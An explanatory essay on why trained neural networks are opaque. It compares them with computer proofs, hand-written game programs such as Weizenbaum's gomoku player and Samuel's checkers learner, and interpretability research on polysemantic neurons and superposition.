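A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Network A, with its nine weights, easily passes this test, while Llama fails it by any standard of "reasonable". Lipton uses the test to attack the common belief that some types of model are transparent and neural networks are not, since a rule list with thousands of entries can be harder to follow than a compact network. He also notes that a large model may need only a few steps to make a prediction. Nobody could keep in mind a whole tree of yes-or-no questions with a million possible endings, but if the tree is evenly balanced, any one prediction takes only 20 questions.

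A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. But people can misunderstand a weight even when it is clearly labelled. Lipton points out that in a model that predicts flu from a weighted sum of facts about a patient, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight is therefore not a reliable sign of whether vaccinated people catch flu more or less often.

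The third answer, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data they haven't seen. Lipton (2016) says deep networks have no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton's framework but calls a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical route from input to output is open to scrutiny. A published language model meets this definition but not Lipton's.

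Kathleen Creel's distinction between a system's algorithm, its code and a particular run helps to show what people don't understand about a neural network. A program that sorts a list of names might use an algorithm that keeps swapping neighbouring names that are in the wrong order. The code carries out the algorithm, and a run can add rounding errors or faults of its own. Someone who runs Llama can log the run in great detail and read the code, but the code mostly multiplies activations by weights. Whatever method the network has for answering a question is in the weights, and the code is the same for any weights. Duede and Davey therefore count trained networks as opaque at the level of the code as well as the algorithm, because nobody knows the algorithm and so nobody can see how the code carries it out.

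### A proof too long to read

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977 that depended on a computer. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needed five colours, and they argued that this map would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. The computer ran for over a month to verify that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. Duede and Davey describe this check more simply, as finding a four-colouring for each arrangement. No human can read the whole proof step by step.

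Appel and Haken's computer proof is essentially opaque to all mathematicians if every step is relevant, but it isn't opaque at all if the procedure is what matters. Appel and Haken designed the check, and at any moment during the month it ran, they could in principle have said which arrangement the computer had reached and what it was testing.

Philosophers have disagreed about what this means for the theorem. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematics had become partly experimental, because accepting the theorem involves trusting that carefully written programs are reliable, which is a claim about equipment. Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that the computer only performs the mathematicians' own reasoning for them, and that relying on it is more like relying on one's memory of having proved an earlier step. Duede and Davey side with Burge. They then imagine a network trained on graphs (sets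 of points joined by lines, which can stand for maps), some of which can be coloured with four colours and some not. The network has never made a mistake, and within about a minute it reports that all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases pass, but nobody can say what it checked. Duede and Davey think its record gives people a reason to expect it to be right, as they might trust a genius whose explanations they can't follow, but doesn't give them mathematical knowledge.

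They think that if a network outputs a full proof and an ordinary program with a known procedure checks it, people can still know that the theorem is true, even though the network is opaque and the proof is too long to read.

### The trained network and its training

Opacity can also concern how a network came to have its weights. In 2023 the computer scientist Anders Søgaard gave the two kinds of opacity separate names. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why its inputs lead to the outputs they do. It is training-opaque if they cannot explain how its training data led to its weights.

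Duede and Davey's claim that there is nothing mysterious about training seems to conflict with Søgaard's view, but they are talking about the rule for updating the weights, and he is talking about the weights that result. Backpropagation is in the textbooks, and students on a first course often write their own version. But a person can know the rule perfectly and have no idea why it led to these weights and not others.

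The philosopher Florian Boge drew a similar distinction in 2022 between how a network learns and what it has learned, and argued that people can investigate either without the other. One of his examples comes from particle physics. Physicists trained a network to pick out the traces of a hypothetical new particle in simulated data. They then adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer carried any information. In one version of the simulation, the network lost all ability to recognise the particle. In another it kept some ability until the physicists also removed the information in a quantity related to the directions in which particles fly off. So they learned what the network depended on without studying a single weight update. Other researchers have done the reverse, tracking how the hidden layers change during training on patterns of dots that stand for nothing in particular.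 (Greif reads Boge's "how" more broadly, as covering the way a model operates, so the same label can refer to different gaps in knowledge.)

### Whether each kind has a single source

Søgaard lists five properties that people have blamed for opacity:

- size, the number of weights
- continuity, the use of smoothly varying numbers instead of discrete symbols
- nonlinearity, which ReLU and similar functions introduce
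- instrumentality, meaning that nobody has assigned the hidden neurons a meaning
- incrementality, meaning that training updates the weights on small batches of examples in a particular order

Søgaard takes a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small tree of if-then questions, adds one of the properties that might cause opacity, and checks whether the result is opaque. A tree with a condition such as "over six feet tall" uses a continuous quantity and is easy to follow. People understand many tax systems that are nonlinear in much the same way as a ReLU, with a rate that applies only above a threshold. Treating volume times density as a single quantity, mass, doesn't confuse people either. But no one can follow a tree with millions of nested conditions. Søgaard concludes that inference-opacity comes from size and training-opacity from incrementality.

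A large system isn't always opaque. A balanced decision tree with a million endings is very large, yet the answers to 20 questions explain any one of its predictions. It is opaque only if explaining it "in general" requires a person to keep the whole tree in mind. A telephone directory has a great many entries but is easy to understand. The four-colour program went through a huge number of steps, but a few pages were enough to describe them. Size seems to make a system opaque when nobody has a short description of what all its parts do together, so opacity depends on the description as much as on the number of parts.

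Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of three neurons and at most 25 weights. Anyone can trace an input through it in a minute or two, but the researchers found rival accounts of its procedure that fitted equally well. The network is a counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis if saying why it gives an output means naming the procedure, but not if it means doing the arithmetic.

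Testing the properties one at a time can also miss combinations. Søgaard answers that some methods people usually call transparent are also large, instrumental and incremental. He admits he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

The order of the training examples can't fully explain why training is opaque, because gradient descent can use the entire training set for every update. Even then, different random starting weights can lead to different networks. In the one-weight example from exclusive-or, any step size above 1 makes each update overshoot by more than the error it was correcting, so the loss climbs. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that larger networks trained this way tend to drift to the edge of this unstable region, where the standard analysis no longer guarantees progress, yet the loss keeps falling over the long run. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How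 Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, include this among the phenomena that researchers struggle to explain even with full access to the training.

### Random labels, and why networks generalise

For years the best-known puzzle about training was why networks do well on examples they weren't trained on. One traditional explanation was that a model generalises when it is too limited to memorise its training data and so has to find a real pattern. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that ruled this out for ordinary image networks. They replaced the labels on 50,000 photographs in ten categories with random ones, and the networks learned to reproduce the random labels perfectly, which showed that they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. These networks did no better than guessing on new photographs, but the same kind of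 network, with the same settings, generalised well when the labels were correct.

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that long-standing theory can explain this result, which many people had taken to mean that deep learning needed a new theory. His main idea is that a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still favour simple solutions when they fit the data.

Hoeffding's bound shows how this can work. To cover 1,000 networks at once, a tester divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose someone chooses a suitable code for writing down networks before seeing the data, and gives a network that takes K bits to write down a share of 2^(−K). With n training examples, the gap between that network's training score and its true success rate is then, with 95% confidence, less than

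√((K·ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n)

With 50,000 photographs, the margin is about 8 percentage points for a network that can be described in 1,000 bits and 26 points for one that needs 10,000. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces the list generally can't be described in fewer. Its margin is 107 points, which is no guarantee. The same formula therefore covers both halves of the experiment, provided that the networks trained on correct labels have short descriptions.

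The formula doesn't explain why gradient descent finds networks with short descriptions, or show what any of those networks does. A researcher could be sure that a network will generalise and still not know whether it recognises wolves by their faces or by the snow, because snow is a simple pattern too.

### Training as a complex system

Stein and Raidl use the random-label experiment to make a narrower point, that changing the training data changes how quickly training converges and how well the trained network generalises. They argue that training is a complex system, in the sense that scientists use for weather or animal populations, and that this is why it is hard to understand.

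One of the three features they identify is sensitivity to starting conditions, which they illustrate with a formula from population biology. The formula multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, then by 4, and is applied again to the result. After ten rounds, a start of 0.51 gives 0.530 and 0.52 gives 0.996. In networks, they say, the way engineers draw the random starting weights matters more than the exact values. In one experiment, changing only the range of the random numbers altered the test error by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network trained successfully with one way of drawing the weights and failed to train with another.

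The second difficulty is feedback. In the one-weight example, the slope was easy to calculate because the other eight weights stayed fixed. When all nine move at once, each update changes the slopes that determine the next update. With billions of weights, nobody has found a manageable formula for the path they take, so researchers run experiments and generalise from the results, which risks bias and overstatement.

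Training is also sensitive to the data and its order. How well networks learned to classify shapes depended on whether they saw simple squares and circles first, and on when training moved on to harder shapes. In another experiment, researchers altered one training image too slightly for a person to notice, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. Because they designed the alteration to have this effect, the result doesn't show that ordinary training is so fragile.

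Stein and Raidl argue persuasively that a network can be opaque even to people with full access to it. A laboratory that has saved the code, the data, the order of the data and the starting weights can replay the training exactly, apart from small hardware effects, but its engineers may still be unable to predict what a different starting choice would do. Stein and Raidl also suggest that some of this opacity may be irreducible and that efforts to reduce it might be "a pipe dream", but their examples don't establish that. One of their comparisons is a classic model of predators and prey. Nobody can write a useful formula for the fate of each animal in it, but they note that biologists can describe mathematically how the two populations rise and fall. Wilson's account of generalisation is similarly coarse. It explains something about the outcome of training without tracing the path of each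 weight.

### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases. The scoring rule is imaginary, and a lender uses it to add up points for an applicant's income, debts and late payments. Real credit scoring can be fairly similar. Lipton reports that FICO, whose scores many American lenders use, trains its models with logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum, and that it cites interpretability as a reason.

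| Case | Opaque to whom, and why | Could a person work through every step? | Does anyone know the procedure? | Does anyone know how it came to be this way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scoring rule | Applicants, because of secrecy | Yes, once the lender publishes it | Yes, the lender does | Yes, people chose the points |
| Four-colour proof of 1977 | Everyone, if every step is relevant, because of length | No | Yes, its authors wrote it | Yes |
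| Trained exclusive-or network with six hidden neurons | Nobody, if only the arithmetic is relevant; otherwise everyone | Yes | Rival accounts fit equally well | The update rule is known, and someone with the records can replay the training |
| Large language model | Everyone, including its makers, because of scale and learning | No | Not in general | The update rule is known, but not why it led to these weights |

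If the scoring rule were published, any applicant who can add could understand it. Reading faster or living longer would help mathematicians check the four-colour proof, but they already know what the computer was doing. The exclusive-or network has the opposite problem, because its steps are easy to follow but people disagree about what procedure it carries out. A language model has both problems, so making it small enough for a person to check the arithmetic by hand would not be enough to explain how it works.

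## How small rule-based game programs are opaque

Computer programs puzzled people long before anyone could train a large neural network. Joseph Weizenbaum's *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* (1962) describes a program for the game five in a row that generally beat beginners and struck many observers as intelligent. R. C. Shepardson, his colleague at General Electric, wrote the program to Weizenbaum's design. The article gives the whole method in a little over two pages.

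### A program for five in a row

In gomoku, two players take turns marking squares on a 19-by-19 board, and the first to get five adjacent marks in a straight line wins. *Gomoku* (2021) points out that these rules are easy to program, so the interesting part is the method for choosing a move.

Weizenbaum's program checks every run of five consecutive squares, because a player wins by filling one. A square away from the edges lies in twenty of these runs, five in each of four directions. The program ignores any run that contains both players' marks, since neither player can complete it. A run with only one player's marks is worth 5 points to that player if it contains one mark, 25 for two, 80 for three and 1,000 for four. The value of an empty square to a player is the total for all the runs through it.

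Suppose the human player has three marks in a row with open space around them. The empty square at either end of the row lies in two runs that contain all three marks, one that contains two and one that contains one. It is therefore worth 80 + 80 + 25 + 5 = 190 points to the player. Elsewhere the machine has two marks in a row, and by the same method the square at the end of that row is worth 80 points to the machine. The program then gives each empty square near a mark a score:

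score = K1 · (value to the player) + R · K2 · (value to the machine)

K1 and K2 are constants that the programmer sets, and R is the value of the machine's best square divided by the value of the player's best square. With both constants at 1, blocking the player's row scores 190. R is 80/190, or about 0.42, so extending the machine's own row scores 34, and the program blocks. If instead the machine has the row of three and the player has the row of two, R is about 2.4. Extending then scores 451 and blocking scores 80, so the program attacks. It breaks ties at random, and a separate test makes sure it completes a row of four if it has one and otherwise blocks the player's. The program doesn't examine the player's replies.

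Someone playing against the program sees it build its own rows for a while, then turn to defence when danger appears. The division that produces R causes this shift, which Weizenbaum thought helped to create "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

Weizenbaum never managed to beat the program. He had it print the move it would have made in the player's place, and found that beginners often made exactly that move. After many games, a beginner would suddenly start playing quite differently and win regularly. Weizenbaum took the earlier matching moves as evidence that beginners use the same algorithm as the program. But two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways, as Networks A and B do on all four exclusive-or inputs.

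### What an explanation takes away

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in several talks that an activity will seem somehow intelligent to an observer who can't understand how it produces its results. Weizenbaum's article begins with this remark and adds that observers who begin to understand the activity often feel a little fooled, and then call it "merely mechanical". Alan Turing had noticed something similar in a 1948 report, quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025). He wrote that one person might consider a machine intelligent and another might not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour.

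Four years after the game article, Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* applied the same idea to a program that holds a typed conversation. ELIZA looks for keywords and rearranges the sentence around them. One rule keeps whatever stands between "you" and "me", so that "It seems that you hate me" becomes "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum wrote that when someone explains a program like this in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks, "I could have written that."

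On Humphreys's definition, the five-in-a-row program was opaque to the people who played against it, but not to Weizenbaum or Shepardson. It stopped being opaque to anyone who read and understood the article. Its opacity had the first two causes that Burrell identified, lack of access and lack of skill. In Creel's terms, a reader could learn the algorithm from the article, the code from Shepardson and the course of a particular game from the printout.

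Weizenbaum offered his claim about magic as a maxim and reported no experiment on readers. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, thinks Weizenbaum was less interested in the algorithm than in how people interpret it. An explanation changes that interpretation, since nobody who has seen the formula for R needs to imagine a hidden plan. But it doesn't make the program weaker, as Weizenbaum's own losses show, or settle whether good play should be called intelligent. Gonçalves connects the habit of explaining intelligence away with the AI effect, in which people decide that a task never required intelligence once a machine can do it.

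### Choosing a move by search

Many game programs do examine the opponent's replies. The usual method is minimax search, which Arthur Samuel of IBM explained in a 1959 article about a program that played checkers (draughts). It has four steps:

1. The program generates every legal move from the current position, every reply to each move, and so on to a chosen depth.
2. It scores the positions at the end of these sequences, giving high scores to those that are good for the machine.
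3. It works backwards. At each position where the opponent would move, it copies back the lowest score among the possible moves, and where the machine would move, it copies back the highest.
4. It plays the move that ends up with the highest score.

Suppose the program has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can reach a position that scores 9 or one that scores −2. After the second, the scores are 3 and 1. The opponent's best reply would lead to −2 after the first move and 1 after the second, so the program plays the second. As Samuel points out, the program could reach a position like the one that scores 9 only if the opponent cooperated.

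Samuel estimated that following every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of moves. His program could therefore look only a few moves ahead, and it scored the positions it reached with a formula that could give wrong scores. In a small enough game, a program can search to the end and needs to score only wins and losses.

### Nim, and two answers to "why that move?"

In Nim, the players start with several heaps of objects and take turns removing one or more from a single heap. Whoever takes the last object wins. Two short functions in the programming language Python are enough for perfect play:

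```
def moves(heaps):
    return [heaps[:i] + (n,) + heaps[i+1:]
            for i in range(len(heaps)) for n in range(heaps[i])]

def wins(heaps):
    return any(not wins(m) for m in moves(heaps))
```

The first function lists the positions a player can reach in one move. The second uses minimax to check whether a player can force a win. They can if at least one move leaves the opponent in a position where the opponent can't. If all the heaps are empty, there are no moves and the function returns "false", because the other player has just taken the last object. The program plays the first move it finds that leaves the opponent unable to force a win.

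With two heaps of one object each, the player to move must take one and the opponent takes the other, so the position is lost. With heaps of 1 and 2, the player can reduce the 2 to 1, which leaves the opponent in that lost position, and so wins. The program builds up all its answers this way. Of the twelve possible moves from heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it finds that only reducing the heap of 3 to 1 wins.

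Someone who asks why the program made that move can find an answer in a log of its search. For every reply by the opponent, the program had found another winning move, and so on until the table was empty. This is a complete proof that the move wins, but it doesn't show what the position 1, 4, 5 has in common with other lost positions.

The mathematician Charles Bouton discovered what they have in common in 1901. He wrote the size of each heap in binary, then added the columns without carrying, so that a column with an odd number of 1s gave 1 and a column with an even number gave 0.

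| Before the move | Binary | After the move | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 1 | 001 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 | 5 | 101 |
| Sum without carrying | 010 | Sum without carrying | 000 |

Bouton's theorem states that the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when this sum is zero. From a position with a zero sum, any move changes at least one digit in one row, so the sum cannot stay at zero. From any other position, the player can make the sum zero by finding the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s and choosing a heap with a 1 in that column. Changing that 1 to 0, and flipping the heap's digit in every other column with an odd number of 1s, leaves an even number of 1s in every column. The move is legal because the leftmost changed digit went from 1 to 0, which makes the heap smaller. Since the heaps keep shrinking, a player who makes the sum zero every time eventually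 leaves the table empty.

The theorem also works where the search would be impractical. Three heaps of up to 1,000 objects can form about a billion positions, but a person with a pencil can find a winning move in a minute or two.

However, the search program never writes a number in binary or adds up a column, so the theorem does not describe how it works. Someone who said the program works by making the binary sum zero would correctly predict its winning moves but be wrong about how it finds them.

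### Predicting the next move

Someone who knows a program's method may still be unable to predict what it will do next. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) acknowledged that a chess machine might defeat the designer of its program. That would be unlikely if the designer could work out the machine's moves in advance.

A person can do a game program's calculation by hand if it is short enough. Stezano recounts in an article for History.com that Turing wrote a chess program before he had a computer that could run it, so he followed the instructions on paper in a game against his colleague Alick Glennie. Deep Thought, a chess computer of the late 1980s, did far too much calculation for this. *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a set of course notes from UC Irvine, gives its basic speed as 750,000 positions per second. At that speed it could examine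 135 million positions in three minutes. A person examining one position a minute would need more than 250 years to do the same, so even the engineers, who knew the procedure, had to run the machine to learn its move.

Observers may therefore invent reasons for a program's moves. In the first game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor, the computer was losing when it made a puzzling rook move on its 44th turn. According to Nate Silver's 2012 book The Signal and the Noise, Kasparov's team concluded that Deep Blue had calculated twenty or more moves ahead and rejected the natural alternatives because they lost. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a fault had left the program unable to choose a move, so it made an arbitrary one as a fail-safe. The engineers corrected the fault the next day.

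Silver's account relies on Campbell's memory of events about fifteen years earlier. If the account is accurate, the world's strongest player mistook a fault for deep calculation, and he would not have discovered his mistake by studying the position more carefully. Campbell's colleagues could find the explanation because they had the code and a record of what the program had done.

### Patterns nobody wrote

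In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program had criticised a rival program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to gain time by chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett said that nothing in the rival program's code amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out early.

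Suppose a chess program adds a point to its score for every square that its pieces can move to. After each side has advanced the pawn in front of its king two squares, White's queen can move to four squares from where it started. From the right-hand edge of the board, on the fifth row, it could move to thirteen. A program that searches only a few moves ahead could bring the queen out for the extra points without examining the later moves in which the opponent attacks it. This habit would result from the rule about mobility, even though the programmer wrote no rule about bringing out the queen.

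Philosophers can interpret the designer's remark as meaning only that the program behaves as if it contained such a rule, or as meaning that it does contain information favouring early queen moves, spread across its scoring rules and search without being written explicitly in any single part. For a hand-written program, an engineer can at least investigate what causes the early queen moves. If halving the points for mobility stops them, the mobility rule is probably responsible.

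Weizenbaum's program similarly switches visibly between attack and defence during its games, though it has no instruction to change its style on a particular turn. The pattern comes from one short formula, so Weizenbaum could explain it in a sentence.

### Perfect moves without reasons

A chess endgame table takes far more computation than Weizenbaum's formula. A computer lists every possible position with a small set of pieces, such as a king and queen against a king and rook, and marks the ones that are checkmate. It then works backwards, marking positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on until it finds no more. A program with the finished table plays those positions perfectly by looking up each move.

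In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made a table for the chess ending of queen against rook, which experts regarded as a win for the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against Thompson's program and failed to win within the fifty moves the rules allowed. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move. Playing against the table showed that Browne didn't know how to win the ending reliably, even though he knew that the queen should win.

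In a more extreme case from Dennett (2006), a chess program found a forced win that took more than 200 moves without a capture, disproving a long-standing "theorem" of chess. Anyone can check such a win by following the table, but the table shows only that an early move leads to checkmate after a certain number of further moves. It contains no plan that a player could learn and use in another position.

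Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, used the term "human window" for the limits of what people can take in. A program can fall outside the window by storing more than a person could remember or by calculating more than a person could follow. He argued that programs people have to supervise should be built to stay within it, even though the most efficient method for a computer may fall outside it. For Nim, a table covering heaps of up to 3, 4 and 5 objects has 120 entries, the search program stores almost nothing but calculates a lot, and Bouton's rule requires little storage or calculation. Nobody has found an equivalent of Bouton's rule for the longest chess endings, and there may not be one.

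Weizenbaum knew of no method other than exhaustive search that could guarantee even a tie at five in a row. In *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search*, Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens later used a computer to show that the first player can always win two common versions of the game. According to the comments in *gomoku.el*, the version that comes with the text editor GNU Emacs, its programmer doesn't know the forced win, and the program doesn't include it. He can explain how the program chooses every move, but he can't prove that the moves are the best ones. Weizenbaum could likewise explain why his program should give more weight to a run with three marks than to two crossing runs with two marks each, but he had to choose the exact weights by judgement and trial.

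### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel let his program set most of its own weights, which makes it an intermediate case. It chose moves by minimax search and scored positions with a weighted sum of terms. He fixed one term, the advantage in pieces, because it helped define the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and practice would only have made it better at losing them. He wrote 38 other terms, and the program used 16 of them at a time.

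During practice games, the program compared its score for an earlier position with a later score obtained by searching ahead. If the later score was higher, the program had undervalued the earlier position, so the terms that had counted in that position's favour should have counted for more. The program tracked how well each term agreed with these corrections and used the results to set that term's weight and sign. It regularly replaced the least useful term with one from the reserve list.

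The first results were unstable. In 28 games, at least twenty different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel then changed the procedure, partly to make it replace terms less often, and the results were much steadier in a second series of games. After 13 or 14 of those games, many of the program's initial signs had proved wrong.

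Anyone could print the program's current list of terms and see how much each one counted. This is more informative than a list of a network's weights, but the terms' names explain less than they seem to. Samuel described his terms as incomplete and redundant. Where terms overlap, the weight on one depends on which others are present, as in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu. Samuel had discovered some of the terms more or less by accident, and they had little to do with the ideas of checkers players. One measured how the pieces were spread about a diagonal of the board, and a reader could see exactly what it calculated without knowing why it helped.

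Samuel could trace some faults to the procedures he had written. At first the program compared positions using scores from before its latest change of weights, which made the weights swing back and forth. A programming error also disabled part of the learning procedure for some of the second series. Other weaknesses did not come from any particular line of code. For example, after 28 games the program still couldn't win with two kings against one king in a certain corner of the board. Samuel's general explanation was that this kind of learning works best when the results of a move appear soon afterwards.

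In 1962, Samuel's checkers program won a game against a strong player, Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that the win was a major news story and that people took it to mean computers could solve checkers. Samuel had published his explanation of the program three years earlier, so the program was most mysterious to people who had not read the explanation or could not follow it.

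### Comparing the programs with networks

Samuel contrasted his method with what he called the "Neural-Net Approach", in which a randomly connected network would learn from rewards and punishments. He considered his own approach much more efficient, because he could design the program to learn only certain things. The table compares the part of each system that chooses its outputs for both methods and Weizenbaum's, with a modern network representing the neural-net approach.

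| | Weizenbaum's program | Samuel's program | Large trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the steps? | Weizenbaum | Samuel chose the search and the terms; practice games set most of the weights | People chose the overall calculation; training determined the procedure that the weights carry out |
| Do the parts have intended meanings? | Yes | The terms do, but nobody intended a learned weight to have its particular value | The layers have intended roles, but individual weights and most hidden neurons do not |
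| Can someone trace a fault to a line? | Usually | Yes, if it is in the written procedure; not always if it comes from the weights | Yes, if it is in the surrounding code; generally not if training produced it |
| How long is an explanation of the whole method? | About two pages | An article of about twenty pages and the current list of weights | Nobody has written one |

The source code of *gomoku*, another five-in-a-row program, has a question mark where the author's name should be, but one line still records what a constant was meant to do. It sets the constant to 4 and describes it as the "Importance of attack", on a scale from 1 to 16. A reader who thinks the program is too cautious can see which number to change. KataGo's developers had no equivalent constant when they learned that the program could lose a large ring of stones, so they added training games that began from such positions.

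Dennett described a similar contrast in 1986. Some systems are "designed all the way down", so that every small part has a function from the start. In others, much of the activity has no purpose at first, and the system later uses some of it, perhaps for several purposes. A hidden neuron in a trained network is more like the second case. It started with random weights and no assigned function, though it may come to play a definite role.

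These differences are clear when the program is small. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* reports that Richard Greenblatt gave his 1960s chess program, MacHack VI, fifty rules of thumb based on his own knowledge of the game. One person can remember writing fifty rules, but Deep Blue's hardware recognised about 8,000 patterns in a position, and it is much harder to foresee how that many scoring rules will interact. Programmers also commonly let a computer adjust the constants in a hand-written chess program, as Samuel did with his checkers program, so some of its numbers have no human reasoning behind them.

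Outside games, the difference in length can almost disappear. The Linux kernel has roughly 40 million lines of code. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read it once, and thousands of people would have changed it in the meantime. Weizenbaum joked in 1962 that programs so complicated that their own authors lose track of them must have the highest IQs. In his 1976 book Computer Power and Human Reason, he treated incomprehensible programs as a serious danger, because organisations had come to depend on systems that no one in them understood as a whole.

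Code may also fail to fulfil its written purpose. In 1966 Christopher Strachey published a checkers program in *Scientific American* to teach readers about programming. The magazine's *Prescient but Not Perfect* describes how a reader returned to the article many years later and found a serious mismatch between Strachey's design and his code. That reader could check the code against the design, but in a very large program the design records may be missing or out of date, and a fault may arise from two parts that each work as intended. An engineer may then have to experiment on the running program, changing one part at a time to see what happens, much as researchers do with a neural network.

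The engineer still has some advantages. People usually divide large programs into named parts with limited jobs, so a team can often explain the part that schedules tasks or reads a disk without understanding the other 40 million lines. Someone wrote or approved most of those lines for a reason, which the project's history may record. The equivalent history for a network's weights is a list of training updates, each of which reduced the loss on some examples without recording a purpose for the weights it changed.

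## Why reading the weights and neurons does not give an explanation

To find out what a neuron is for, researchers can run the network on thousands of inputs and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If these are all photographs of dogs, they label the neuron "dog". *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) calls this the oldest tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, but says the field has largely moved past it. A neuron can have several meanings, a list of neurons has no stated threshold for inclusion, and interpretations from one study did not hold in the next.

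### The number of parts and the missing design

The most obvious obstacle is size. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times. At ten minutes each, labelling them all would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A company could divide the work among many people, and a computer can do much of it. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that using the language model Llama 3.1 to describe 1.5 million features from GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Size is not the only obstacle, because someone who studies a single neuron for an hour may still not know what it is for.

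Because a network's steps come from training rather than a human designer, nobody has a record of what each neuron is for. This doesn't fully explain why networks are hard to read, though. A part that nobody designed can still have a clear function, as a heart does, and some trained neurons are much easier to label than others.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested how readable neurons are in a language model that lets through only the most strongly activated ones for each token. A second model described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new examples, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. It was right 87% of the time, compared with about 61% for neurons from an ordinary network with about the same loss and 50% for guessing. Both networks learned their weights in training, so learning can't be the whole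 reason that neurons are hard to read. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier, similar result, in which changing only the non-linear function substantially increased the share of neurons that people could interpret, with little or no drop in performance.

### A neuron for cats and cars

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Some neurons in networks like this respond to simple features, such as curves, but one in InceptionV1 "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

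When this neuron is active, an observer can't tell from it alone whether the photograph shows a cat or a car. The network usually distinguishes the two, so the information must be in the activations of several neurons together, and reading neurons one at a time can miss it. But information spread over many parts isn't always hard to read. The number 365 is spread over three digits, none of which is much use alone, and anyone who understands place value can combine them. To read a network in the same way, a person would need to know its rule for combining neurons, and it would help to know why the same neuron responds to both cats and cars.

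### Five features in two numbers

For several years the leading answer was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed how this could work in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). One of their networks takes in five numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, and is trained to compress them into two hidden numbers and then recover the original five.

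The network gives each feature a direction in the plane of the two hidden numbers. If the strengths are x1 to x5 and the directions are w1 to w5, it computes:

h = x1·w1 + x2·w2 + x3·w3 + x4·w4 + x5·w5
output i = ReLU(wi·h + b)

Here wi·h measures how far h points in the direction wi, and b is a bias. Two features can have directions at right angles, which don't overlap. Five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, but the network can point them at the corners of a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81.

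Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five totals are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, but the correct outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The ReLU removes the two negative totals. A bias of −0.31 cancels the two small positive ones, but it also lowers feature 1 to 0.69. The network can correct this with directions about 1.2 long and a bias of about −0.45, although a feature weaker than 0.31 will still come out as 0. The table uses the simpler version, with directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31.

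| Feature | Its direction in the two hidden numbers | Output when only 1 is present | Output when 1 and 2 are present | Output when 1 and 3 are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows an error that this arrangement can cause. Features 1 and 3 are present, but the network misses both and reports feature 2, which is absent. Astral Codex Ten describes the same kind of mistake with words, where a network that stores "dog" and "heart" at the same time might read the result as "apple".

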